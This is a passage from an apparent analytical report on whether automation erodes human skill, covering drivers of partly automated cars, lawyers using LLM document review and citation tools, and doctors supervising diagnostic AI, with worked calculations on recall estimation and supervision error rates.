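Some experts think Level 3 drivers should keep watching the road even though they don't have to. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight people who train Dutch driving examiners in a similar fake self-driving car in real traffic jams. The examiners' trainers kept scanning the traffic and took control 43 times without any request from the car. The researchers suggest that a licence test should assess how well drivers anticipate trouble and manage the system, as well as how they respond to a signal. However, the researchers had told participants that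 monitoring was their main task and asked them to think aloud, so the experiment is weak evidence of how ordinary owners would behave if they had a phone to use for an hour.

People can evidently learn to take over from the car in a few days, but the Nottingham drivers practised every day. An owner who has to take over twice a year would not get that practice, and a better system would require it even less often. This is Bainbridge's irony that the most reliable systems need the most driver training.

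### Do drivers get worse at driving?

Much of the research that people cite as evidence of lost driving skill covers the minutes after automation ends. In one German experiment, 19 people followed a car in a simulator for 12 kilometres, travelled 33 kilometres in an automated convoy, and then drove another 12 kilometres themselves. In the convoy, the gap to the car in front was only 0.3 seconds, or about 8 metres at 100 kilometres an hour.

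Before the convoy, the drivers left an average gap of 2.7 seconds. Afterwards they left 2.1 seconds, and a few let it shrink to half a second. A control group that drove manually throughout did not shorten its gap. The most likely explanation is that the drivers in the convoy had got used to seeing a car close in front of them. By the end of the last stretch, which took about six minutes, the gap was back to roughly what it had been just before the convoy.

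The drivers also wandered more within their lane after the automation, but the control group did too at the same point, so tiredness could explain this just as well. The experiment is good evidence that following distance carries over briefly into manual driving, but not that drivers lost a skill. Most drivers will also never drive 8 metres behind another car at that speed.

*Impact of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Driver Skills*, a review by the Center for Automotive Research, an American research organisation, concludes that people who have just taken over after a period of automation drive worse than people who have been driving all along. On lasting effects, it says only that prolonged use of automation "may cause" a loss of skills.

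Newer research has not filled the gap. In a typical case, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) acknowledges that its experiment was too short to show how people adapt even over days, and calls for longer studies. The Nottingham study lasted a week and the two field trials up to two months, but none of them set out to measure whether people had become worse at driving without automation. Measuring this would require testing drivers' car control and hazard spotting before they buy a car with partial automation and again a year or two later, and comparing them with similar people who bought a car without it.

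A rough calculation suggests that experienced drivers may not lose much skill to systems that drive only on highways. Limited-access highways account for about a third of the miles Americans drive, according to Reagan and colleagues. If a system did 70% of that driving, its owner would still drive more than three-quarters of their miles unassisted. In the simple model of practice and forgetting described earlier, which uses invented numbers, skill would settle at 0.79 instead of 0.83. But a system like Tesla's also works on city streets, and an owner who uses it everywhere could get very little practice. Skills used mostly on highways, such as merging at speed, could also fade even if other driving skills don't.

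### People who learn to drive with automation

Experienced drivers have already learned the skills that automation might erode, but a learner whose car always keeps its own distance might never get a feel for how much room it needs to stop. Automation could also help a nervous beginner by taking over the steering, which would leave more attention for reading the traffic.

Nobody seems to know which is more likely. *Driving skills and vehicle automation* (2019), from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), found that earlier research had mostly assumed experienced drivers. The question of how automation affects learners and new drivers "remained largely unanswered". The institute had commissioned the Technical University of Munich to study this question, and the main result was a list of research still to be done.

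In RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), the Nottingham researcher Emily Shaw said that training for automated vehicles was no different from training for manual ones. It would be easier to teach learners about automation, since they have to take lessons anyway, than to teach Britain's roughly 40 million licence holders, who don't expect ever to take another test.

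### The comparison with satellite navigation

Researchers know more about how satellite navigation affects people's sense of direction, because drivers have used it for decades. In a study published in 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, neuroscientists at McGill University, tested 50 regular drivers in a virtual environment. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years after the first test, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime.

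Research on automated driving lacks this kind of follow-up, but this one included only 13 people, and they chose for themselves how much to use the device. The heavier users did not report having a worse sense of direction to begin with, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that poor navigators relied on the device more.

Failing to learn a particular place is also different from losing the ability to navigate. In an earlier experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, people who walked unfamiliar routes with satellite navigation drew less accurate maps of them than people who had first walked them with a guide. The satellite navigation users had learned less about those routes, but they might still have been able to find their way around another town well with a paper map.

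Anticipating that a van is about to pull out relies on memory and planning, as navigation does. Steering and braking are closer to hand-flying, which the pilots retained much better than navigation. If drivers follow the same pattern, someone who has relied on automation for years would probably still handle the car well on an empty road but read busy traffic less well. A parking-lot test of steering and braking would not detect that decline in reading traffic.

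### Cars without a steering wheel

None of these problems arise for a passenger who can't take over. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The car has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opens an audit of how Tesla certified the car as meeting federal safety rules. If the car gets stuck, Tesla has to deal with it.

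Robotaxi passengers may still need to drive ordinary cars. Someone could take robotaxis to work all year and then hire a car for a holiday in the mountains, where no robotaxi operates. That year without any practice would be a longer break than any Level 2 or Level 3 system imposes. City dwellers who hold a licence but rarely drive are already in this position, and researchers could learn a good deal by testing them. A licence doesn't lapse when its holder stops driving, so hire companies will rent cars to people in both groups.

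## What does AI document review do to lawyers' skills?

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether lawyers who review documents with AI become worse at reviewing them alone. The closest evidence is a 2026 trial in which law students used a chatbot for one task and then did related work without it. They did no worse than students who had not used one. Failure to check AI's work is much better documented. By October 2026, a public database listed more than 2,000 court decisions about material that AI had made up, most often citations to cases that do not exist.

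### How software took over the reading

Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of emails to find them. With technology-assisted review, lawyers start by reading a sample and marking each document as relevant or not. The software learns from these decisions how to rank the rest.

In the version that is probably most widely used, the software keeps learning as the lawyers work. It gives them the highest-ranked documents next, then uses their marks to adjust the ranking. They stop when they are finding hardly anything relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents they missed, they read a random sample of those the software never showed them. Lawyers call this an elusion test.

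To review documents with an LLM, a lawyer writes instructions that describe the case and define what counts as relevant, and the model applies them to every document without needing marked examples. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a product called Relativity aiR, which gives each document a score, a written reason and a note of what could reverse the result. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the lawsuit discussed in the paper, LinkedIn let aiR make the final decisions on relevance while people checked samples of them.

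Lawyers can get much less practice reading documents when they use an LLM than when they use older review software. In a 2026 case study by the law firm Redgrave, human reviewers using the older software marked 34,409 documents out of a collection of 45,004. A lawyer using an LLM might read only a few thousand. That lawyer practices writing instructions and checking samples, but not the long reading through which legal teams used to get to know a case.

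### Three documents in 1,500

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. The system returns 10,000 documents, and 8,000 of those are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system found. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant.

recall = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%

precision = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%

The two are equal here only because the system returned as many documents as were relevant. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure, because a system that returned nothing would have been 99% accurate, while this one, with 4,000 mistakes in a million decisions, was 99.6% accurate.

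In a real case, the lawyers don't know how many relevant documents exist, so they have to estimate recall. The 990,000 discarded documents include 2,000 relevant ones, or about one in 495, so a random sample of 1,500 would contain about three. Each sampled document represents 660 in the discard pile. If the person checking overlooks one relevant document, the estimated number of relevant documents in the pile falls by 660 and the recall estimate rises.

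| Relevant documents the checker recognises | Estimated number missed by the system | Estimated recall (true figure: 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,980 | 80% |
| 2 | 1,320 | 86% |
| 1 | 660 | 92% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

A checker could easily overlook a relevant document that the software ranked low, because such a document probably lacks the names and phrases that make others obviously relevant. An email that says "same arrangement as last spring, but leave it off the invoice" might be the most important document in a bribery case, but only someone who knows what happened last spring would recognize that. A checker who knows less about the case will miss more of these documents, which makes the system appear to have done better.

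Chance adds to the uncertainty. Even a perfect checker would find no relevant documents about one time in 20, and six or more about one time in 11. Finding six or more would put estimated recall at 67% or lower. A much larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not help a checker who can't recognise a relevant document.

An elusion test samples only documents that the human reviewers never saw, so it also can't detect the reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written by an e-discovery consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives an invented example in which estimated recall falls from 76% to 37% once someone also samples the documents the reviewers had read.

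Something similar happened in the Redgrave study, which used documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. The elusion test found nothing relevant, so the older software's reported recall was 100%. A subject expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing how anyone had classified them. The expert judged 73 relevant, but the review process had found only 47 of them (64%). The software had shown nearly all of the 26 missed documents to human reviewers, who had marked them irrelevant.

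Redgrave reported a recall of 88% for aiR, an LLM tool. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) object that the comparison with older software favored the LLM, because human reviewers had filtered only the older software's results. With the same human filter on both, recall was 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the LLM. Their objection is sound, although they are not neutral, having spent years developing the older methods.

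They also warn against treating the expert as infallible. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the reviewers had marked as relevant, and disagreement on this scale is common among professionals. Even one person can be inconsistent. In earlier research by Cormack and Grossman, a state archivist classified documents twice. Of the documents he selected at least once, he selected only 60% to 81% both times, depending on the category.

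Courts differ on how much checking they require. In a lawsuit over insulin prices, the judge ordered a company to sample all its documents, including those that reviewers had already read. In *Schulte*, the judge refused to make LinkedIn disclose its error estimates because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in the documents they received. The plaintiffs have the strongest reason to look for missing documents, but they may have to identify what is missing without those estimates.

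### Do law students reason worse after using AI?

Most trials of AI in legal work have measured only what people produce while using it. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 60 students at the University of Minnesota four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work and randomly assigned who could use GPT-4 for each task. They graded the results without knowing who had used GPT-4.

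| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a complaint | +0.17 | −24% |
| Draft a contract | +0.24 | −32% |
| Draft part of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21% |
| Write a client memo | −0.07 | −12% |

On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, it helped the weakest students more than the others. An employer who saw only the finished work would therefore have found it harder to tell which students needed more training.

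Newer tools improved quality as well as speed. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 follow-up by Schwarcz and other colleagues, law students did better work with either an OpenAI reasoning model or Vincent, a tool that draws its answers from legal sources. Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, reports that 127 students each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, reports that some of the strongest students did worse with AI, which the researchers compared to falling asleep at the wheel. The trial only compared work done with and without AI, so it could not show whether using AI changed what students could do afterwards.

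Four Minnesota law professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz, did measure later unassisted work. About 100 students took part, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks:

1. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar point of property law and write a memo explaining the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
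2. They had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions, without AI or the sources.
3. They had an hour to apply the rule to a new client's situation. Nobody could use AI, but everyone could consult their own first memo.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everyone used Gemini.

The group with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better. On the multiple-choice test, the groups scored almost the same, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers, according to an article by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. The students who had used AI then wrote better second memos without it, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

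Schwarcz told Law360 that AI had helped the students understand the law better (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). The test results don't show this, although six questions might be too few to detect a difference. A simpler explanation for these students' advantage is that they had better notes, because they could consult the memo they had written with Gemini. The advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo, which fits either explanation.

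The trial also didn't test the skill that AI had taken over. Gemini helped students work out a rule from several sources, but they never had to do this again with new sources and no AI. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people did worse after losing a chatbot, and the final problems were the same kind the chatbot had been solving for them. This difference may explain much of the conflict between the two results. Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), calls the evidence on deskilling "complicated".

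A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources. Schwarcz replied that the sources were only 12 pages long and that these students used about 69 minutes on average. But an average so close to the limit could also mean that many of them ran out of time. If so, the comparison made AI look better than it would in an office with a looser deadline.

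In the final task, all the students used Gemini to revise memos. Weak memos tended to improve and strong ones to get worse. Some of this was probably regression to the mean, and there was no comparison group. The students were also tired after nearly three hours of work. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking AI to polish good work just before a deadline.

There is less research on practising lawyers. In Autor and colleagues' study of patent lawyers, only the senior ones did better unassisted work after using AI, which suggests that results from students may not apply to experts. None of these trials can show how years of using AI affect a lawyer's skills.

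### Invented citations

Lawyers can judge document review by its error rate because nobody expects them to find every relevant document. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) contrasts this with most other legal uses of AI, which have no such standard. A brief that cites nine real cases and one invented case is unacceptable, so someone has to check every citation.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name they had put on an invented opinion.

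Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, contains decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had grown to 2,184, or by about five cases a day, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Nobody knows how many filings used AI in those years, so these numbers can't show whether lawyers are becoming more careless or just using AI more. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting invented cases.

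When lawyers file invented cases, it is evidence that they failed to check their citations, but not that they lost skill. Finding out whether a case exists takes a few minutes and little legal knowledge, and a lawyer who files an invented one has usually not looked. Legal skill matters more when the case is real but the court never decided what the brief claims. A lawyer who knows the field may sense that the claim is wrong, while one who doesn't would have to read the decision closely. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas notes that citation-checking software won't catch this kind of error.

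Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that draw on real sources. Newer versions may do better, but in April 2026 a US appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. The lawyer in that case had used CoCounsel, a specialist product from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw.

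Judges and tribunals have made the same mistake. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describes an Indian insolvency ruling that relied on six earlier decisions, three of which did not exist. The bank in the case confirmed that its lawyers had never cited those three. They came from the tribunal's own research and went uncorrected through a first appeal, before India's Supreme Court intervened in July 2026.

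In another Indian case, a trial court relied on four invented decisions. The state's High Court let the result stand because it considered the legal reasoning sound, but the Supreme Court said that relying on fake judgments raised questions of misconduct, not merely of legal error. When a lawyer cites an invented precedent, the other side and the judge each have a chance to notice, but if it first appears in the judge's order, the losing party may have to pay for an appeal to correct it.

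Courts and professional bodies have mostly responded by restating lawyers' existing duties. The State Bar of California told lawyers in 2023 that they must review, validate and correct what generative AI produces. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association said that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and that managing lawyers must set clear policies for their firms. UNC Law Library reports a state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

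Penalties have become harsher in some courts. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the penalty might have been lighter if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing.

Fines and certificates give lawyers a reason to look up every case, but they do less to ensure that lawyers can judge whether an argument is sound. Lawyers can meet California's duty to validate AI's work only if they have the knowledge to do so, which a junior lawyer may still be acquiring.

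### Was document review good training?

Cline's *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* makes the fullest case for concern about junior lawyers. When they write a first draft, they have to organise the argument, commit to a position and find out from a senior lawyer what they got wrong. If AI writes the draft, they have to judge it before they have learned from making those mistakes themselves. Searching for cases by hand also shows them how areas of law relate to each other, which a short list of relevant cases does not. A confident AI answer may also hide how uncertain the law is, so juniors get less practice at judging their chances of winning.

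Cline offers no data on whether any of this has happened. The Minnesota trial also counts against her strongest claim, that a competent AI draft teaches a junior less than no draft at all. Students who started with AI understood the law about as well as the others. But each of them wrote only one memo with AI, and Cline is worried about lawyers who rarely write one alone.

Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* reports on interviews with 16 leaders of large law firms, who worried more about firms giving juniors advanced work before they were ready than about juniors missing routine work. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, the law professor Nik Guggenberger warns that automating junior work could leave "no real material" for training, even if firms were still willing to pay for it.

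The most quoted numbers come from LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap*, a survey of 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland. It reports that 72% named deep legal reasoning and argumentation as the biggest skills gap among junior lawyers and 69% named checking sources, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer. LexisNexis also describes the 72% as people concerned that juniors using AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning, which is different from saying that juniors already lack it.

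Only 2% said that AI "mainly strengthens learning". The other 98% did not necessarily think it was harmful, since some may have seen both benefits and drawbacks. LexisNexis sells legal AI and presents its product as part of the solution. The survey recorded opinions and did not test junior lawyers' reasoning.

Some lawyers argue that juniors lose little by handing routine work to AI. Alessandro Galtieri, deputy general counsel at Colt Technology Services, told LexisNexis that drafting and marking up contracts is "often just drudgery", and that juniors should learn how to instruct AI instead. Tony Randle of the law firm Shoosmiths expects juniors to learn faster if AI explains its reasoning while it does the repetitive work.

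The reply is more convincing for document review than for drafting. Cline bases her argument on research showing that people become experts by attempting tasks slightly beyond their ability and getting prompt feedback. A junior lawyer whose draft comes back with corrections gets both, but someone marking thousands of emails as relevant or irrelevant may never hear which decisions were wrong. In the Redgrave study, first-pass reviewers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, even though they had marked tens of thousands. Experts disagree with each other too, but the result gives little reason to think that people learn good judgment just by reviewing many documents.

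Reading documents can still teach lawyers about the case, even if it does little for their general skills. The person who understands the email about "last spring" may be a junior who spent a month reading the company's correspondence. If an LLM reads everything and the lawyers see only samples, a firm may have nobody who knows the case well enough to check the discarded documents. The firm could avoid this by having whoever will check them first read a large share of the documents the LLM marked as relevant, although that would use up some of the time the LLM saved.

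## Can a person who supervises an AI catch its mistakes?

People who supervise an AI catch some of its mistakes and miss many others. They also sometimes add mistakes by overruling it when it was right. If the system is accurate enough, they can add more mistakes than they catch, making the results worse. How well people supervise AI matters because courts already expect lawyers to check what a chatbot writes, and European law will require human oversight of most medical AI from 2028.

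### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists thought an AI had produced, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

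| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of right (28) and wrong (12) suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced group did as well as that. Its members had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

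Nobody graded the images without a suggestion, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from wrong advice doing harm and how much from right advice helping. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's health was at stake.

A smaller British experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, compared the same ten breast-screening readers with and without AI and tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience and assessed 60 mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of these and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it, Sánchez reports. Experienced readers could see most of these cancers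 on their own, but the lack of a mark from the AI seems to have persuaded them that there was nothing to find.

Doctors who use an LLM face a different kind of wrong advice, one that comes with a fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

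Physicians offered error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which neither group was offered wrong advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, so it usually did not follow the error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

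Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem.

People defer to bad advice from humans as well as from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice and were told it came from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered about equally in both cases. However, an AI gives far more advice than any colleague and repeats the same error in every hospital that uses it.

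### When the advice is right

People may reject an AI's good advice as often as they accept its bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The advice was about 80% accurate in most of the experiments. When it contradicted their diagnosis, participants changed their minds 28% of the time.

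The pooled results suggest that doctors who started with the right diagnosis kept it at least four times as often as they gave in to bad advice. But doctors who started with the wrong diagnosis also tended to keep it, nearly twice as often as they accepted a correction. The share of disagreements in which doctors switched ranged from 13% among radiologists reading knee scans to 44% among orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures.

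Committing to an answer first may explain some of the contrast with the study by Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists saw the AI's suggestion from the start. It can't explain all of it, because the order made little difference in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. Radiologists in that experiment followed wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it first and 34% when they saw it second, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

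Doctors can also give good advice too little weight without rejecting it. A conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. The team attributed this to "automation neglect", the reverse of automation bias.

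### Doctor, AI or both together?

In the best-known trial of doctors using an LLM, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

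Many of the physicians may have received worse answers than GPT-4 gave when it worked alone, so the trial doesn't show that they saw the right answer and ignored it. The researchers had carefully refined their own instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians wrote theirs, often with little experience of chatbots. The 92% also comes from only three runs through the six cases, so the estimate of GPT-4's lead over unaided physicians was very imprecise (16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30).

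Later trials found larger benefits. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians the same cases and a customised GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed. One group saw the AI's assessment before making their own, and the other saw it afterwards. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 58 physicians who had all received training on LLMs.

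| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| LLM-trained physicians in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone was not significantly better than the doctors who used it. Goh and colleagues had tested a similar model, so better instructions and a more structured exchange probably account for much of the improvement. The doctors in Pakistan started much lower and gained far more, but still scored 11.5 points below the AI alone.

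Everett and colleagues also noticed that an AI used for a second opinion often repeated the doctor's diagnoses, though it was supposed to assess each case independently. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is a poor check on the doctor's errors, and the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation.

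Doctors in these trials consulted the AI and then wrote their own answers. A supervisor who only approves or rejects the AI's answer probably has less reason to think the case through.

The wider evidence suggests that the result of combining a person with an AI depends on which of them does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but where the AI was better, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

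In one task that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In another, classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a doctor who loses diagnostic skill also loses some of the ability to tell good AI advice from bad.

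Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a conclusion that the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew from such findings in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They expect physicians who correct an AI to make its results worse once it is reliably better than they are. Their evidence includes a test of 377 complex cases in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time. Twenty physicians did so 15.9% of the time on a subset of the same cases.

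Most of this evidence comes from simulations, as the essay acknowledges. One of its authors runs an AI healthcare company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the chatbot experiments on fractions). The review found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone, although AI generally improved physicians' performance, as *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* notes. This supports using AI, but it doesn't show that removing the physician would be better.

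Other results favour keeping people involved. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AIs were the most accurate on written cases, because people and AIs tended to make different errors. In the Swedish breast screening trial mentioned earlier, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that the radiologists and the AI together did not miss more cancers than the usual reading did. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone.

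### When does supervision reduce errors?

Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a supervisor reviews every result. The supervisor corrects a share c of the errors but wrongly overrides a share f of the correct results. The final error rate is then

0.02(1 − c) + 0.98f

If an AI gets 2% of its results wrong, supervision reduces errors only when the share of wrong results that the supervisor fixes is more than 49 times the share of correct results that the supervisor spoils. The threshold is 49 because the AI gives 49 correct results for every wrong one, so the supervisor has many more chances to spoil a good result than to fix a bad one.

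Suppose an AI gets 2% of cases wrong, and its supervisor spoils 1% of its correct results. The supervisor then has to correct more than 49% of the AI's errors to reduce the total number of errors. If they correct only 30%, then in 10,000 cases they fix 60 of the AI's 200 errors and leave 140. They also spoil 98 of the 9,800 correct results. That makes 238 errors, or 2.38%, compared with 2% without supervision.

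The required share rises steeply as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors the supervisor must correct if f = 1% | The same if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 49% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 9.9% |
| 0.5% | Impossible | 19.9% |

The people judging hotel reviews had a much easier target. Their AI was wrong 27% of the time, so their c needed to be only 2.7 times their f, but the ratio was still lower than that.

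This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but missing a cancer is usually much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another scan. If an uncorrected AI error did ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the supervisor in the main example would need to correct only 4.9% of the errors instead of 49%. So supervision makes most sense where the AI's errors are dangerous and a mistaken override does little harm, for instance where an override leads to another test instead of a different treatment. Where a mistaken override could do as much harm as an AI error, as when choosing between two drugs, a hospital needs good evidence about both c and f.

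### How lost skill weakens supervision

To correct an AI's error, a supervisor has to check its work closely enough, recognise what is wrong and trust their own judgment over the machine's. Complacency makes people check less closely, and automation bias makes them too ready to trust the machine. Deskilling makes errors harder to recognise, and people who know their skills have declined may also be less willing to trust themselves.

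In the British mammography experiment, readers using the AI found 39% of the cancers it had missed, though they could find 71% without it, so they had the skill but didn't fully use it. If their unaided detection fell by about a fifth, as it did in the Polish colonoscopy clinics, and the AI's presence still reduced detection by the same proportion, they would find only about 31% of the missed cancers. Combining two studies like this is speculative, but it shows how lost skill and reduced attention could compound each other.

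Lost skill could raise or lower f. A less skilled supervisor might wrongly override the AI more often, or might hardly ever override it. A supervisor who approves everything has a c and an f of zero, so the error rate stays at 2% and the hospital pays for supervision that has no effect.

None of these experiments measured how many errors the same people caught before and after years of working with AI. Dratsch and colleagues found that more experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice, which suggests that skill matters. But their study compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show what happens when one person's skill declines.

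A hospital would struggle to measure c, the share of the AI's errors that its supervisors catch, because errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 cases contain about 20 errors. If the supervisor catches 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 30% to 70%, which is too wide to show whether supervision does more good than harm. Narrowing it to plus or minus 10 percentage points would take nearly 5,000 cases. The hospital would also have to find the errors that both the AI and the supervisor missed, which may take years in cancer screening.

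Researchers get around this by planting errors, but they have to plant a lot of them. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, nearly half of those in the British experiment, and half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan. People probably watch more closely when an AI is wrong this often, so these experiments may overestimate how many errors supervisors catch in ordinary work. But doctors may also try harder when a real patient depends on them.

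Overrides are much easier to count, but the count alone is a poor measure of how well someone supervises. Sánchez notes that a low number could mean that supervisors accept everything or that the AI is very good. Two supervisors with nearly the same number can also differ greatly. In the main example, the supervisor makes 158 overrides in 10,000 cases and ends up with 238 errors. A better supervisor, who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides only 0.4% of its correct results, makes 159 overrides and ends up with 119 errors, half as many.

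### What the law expects of supervisors

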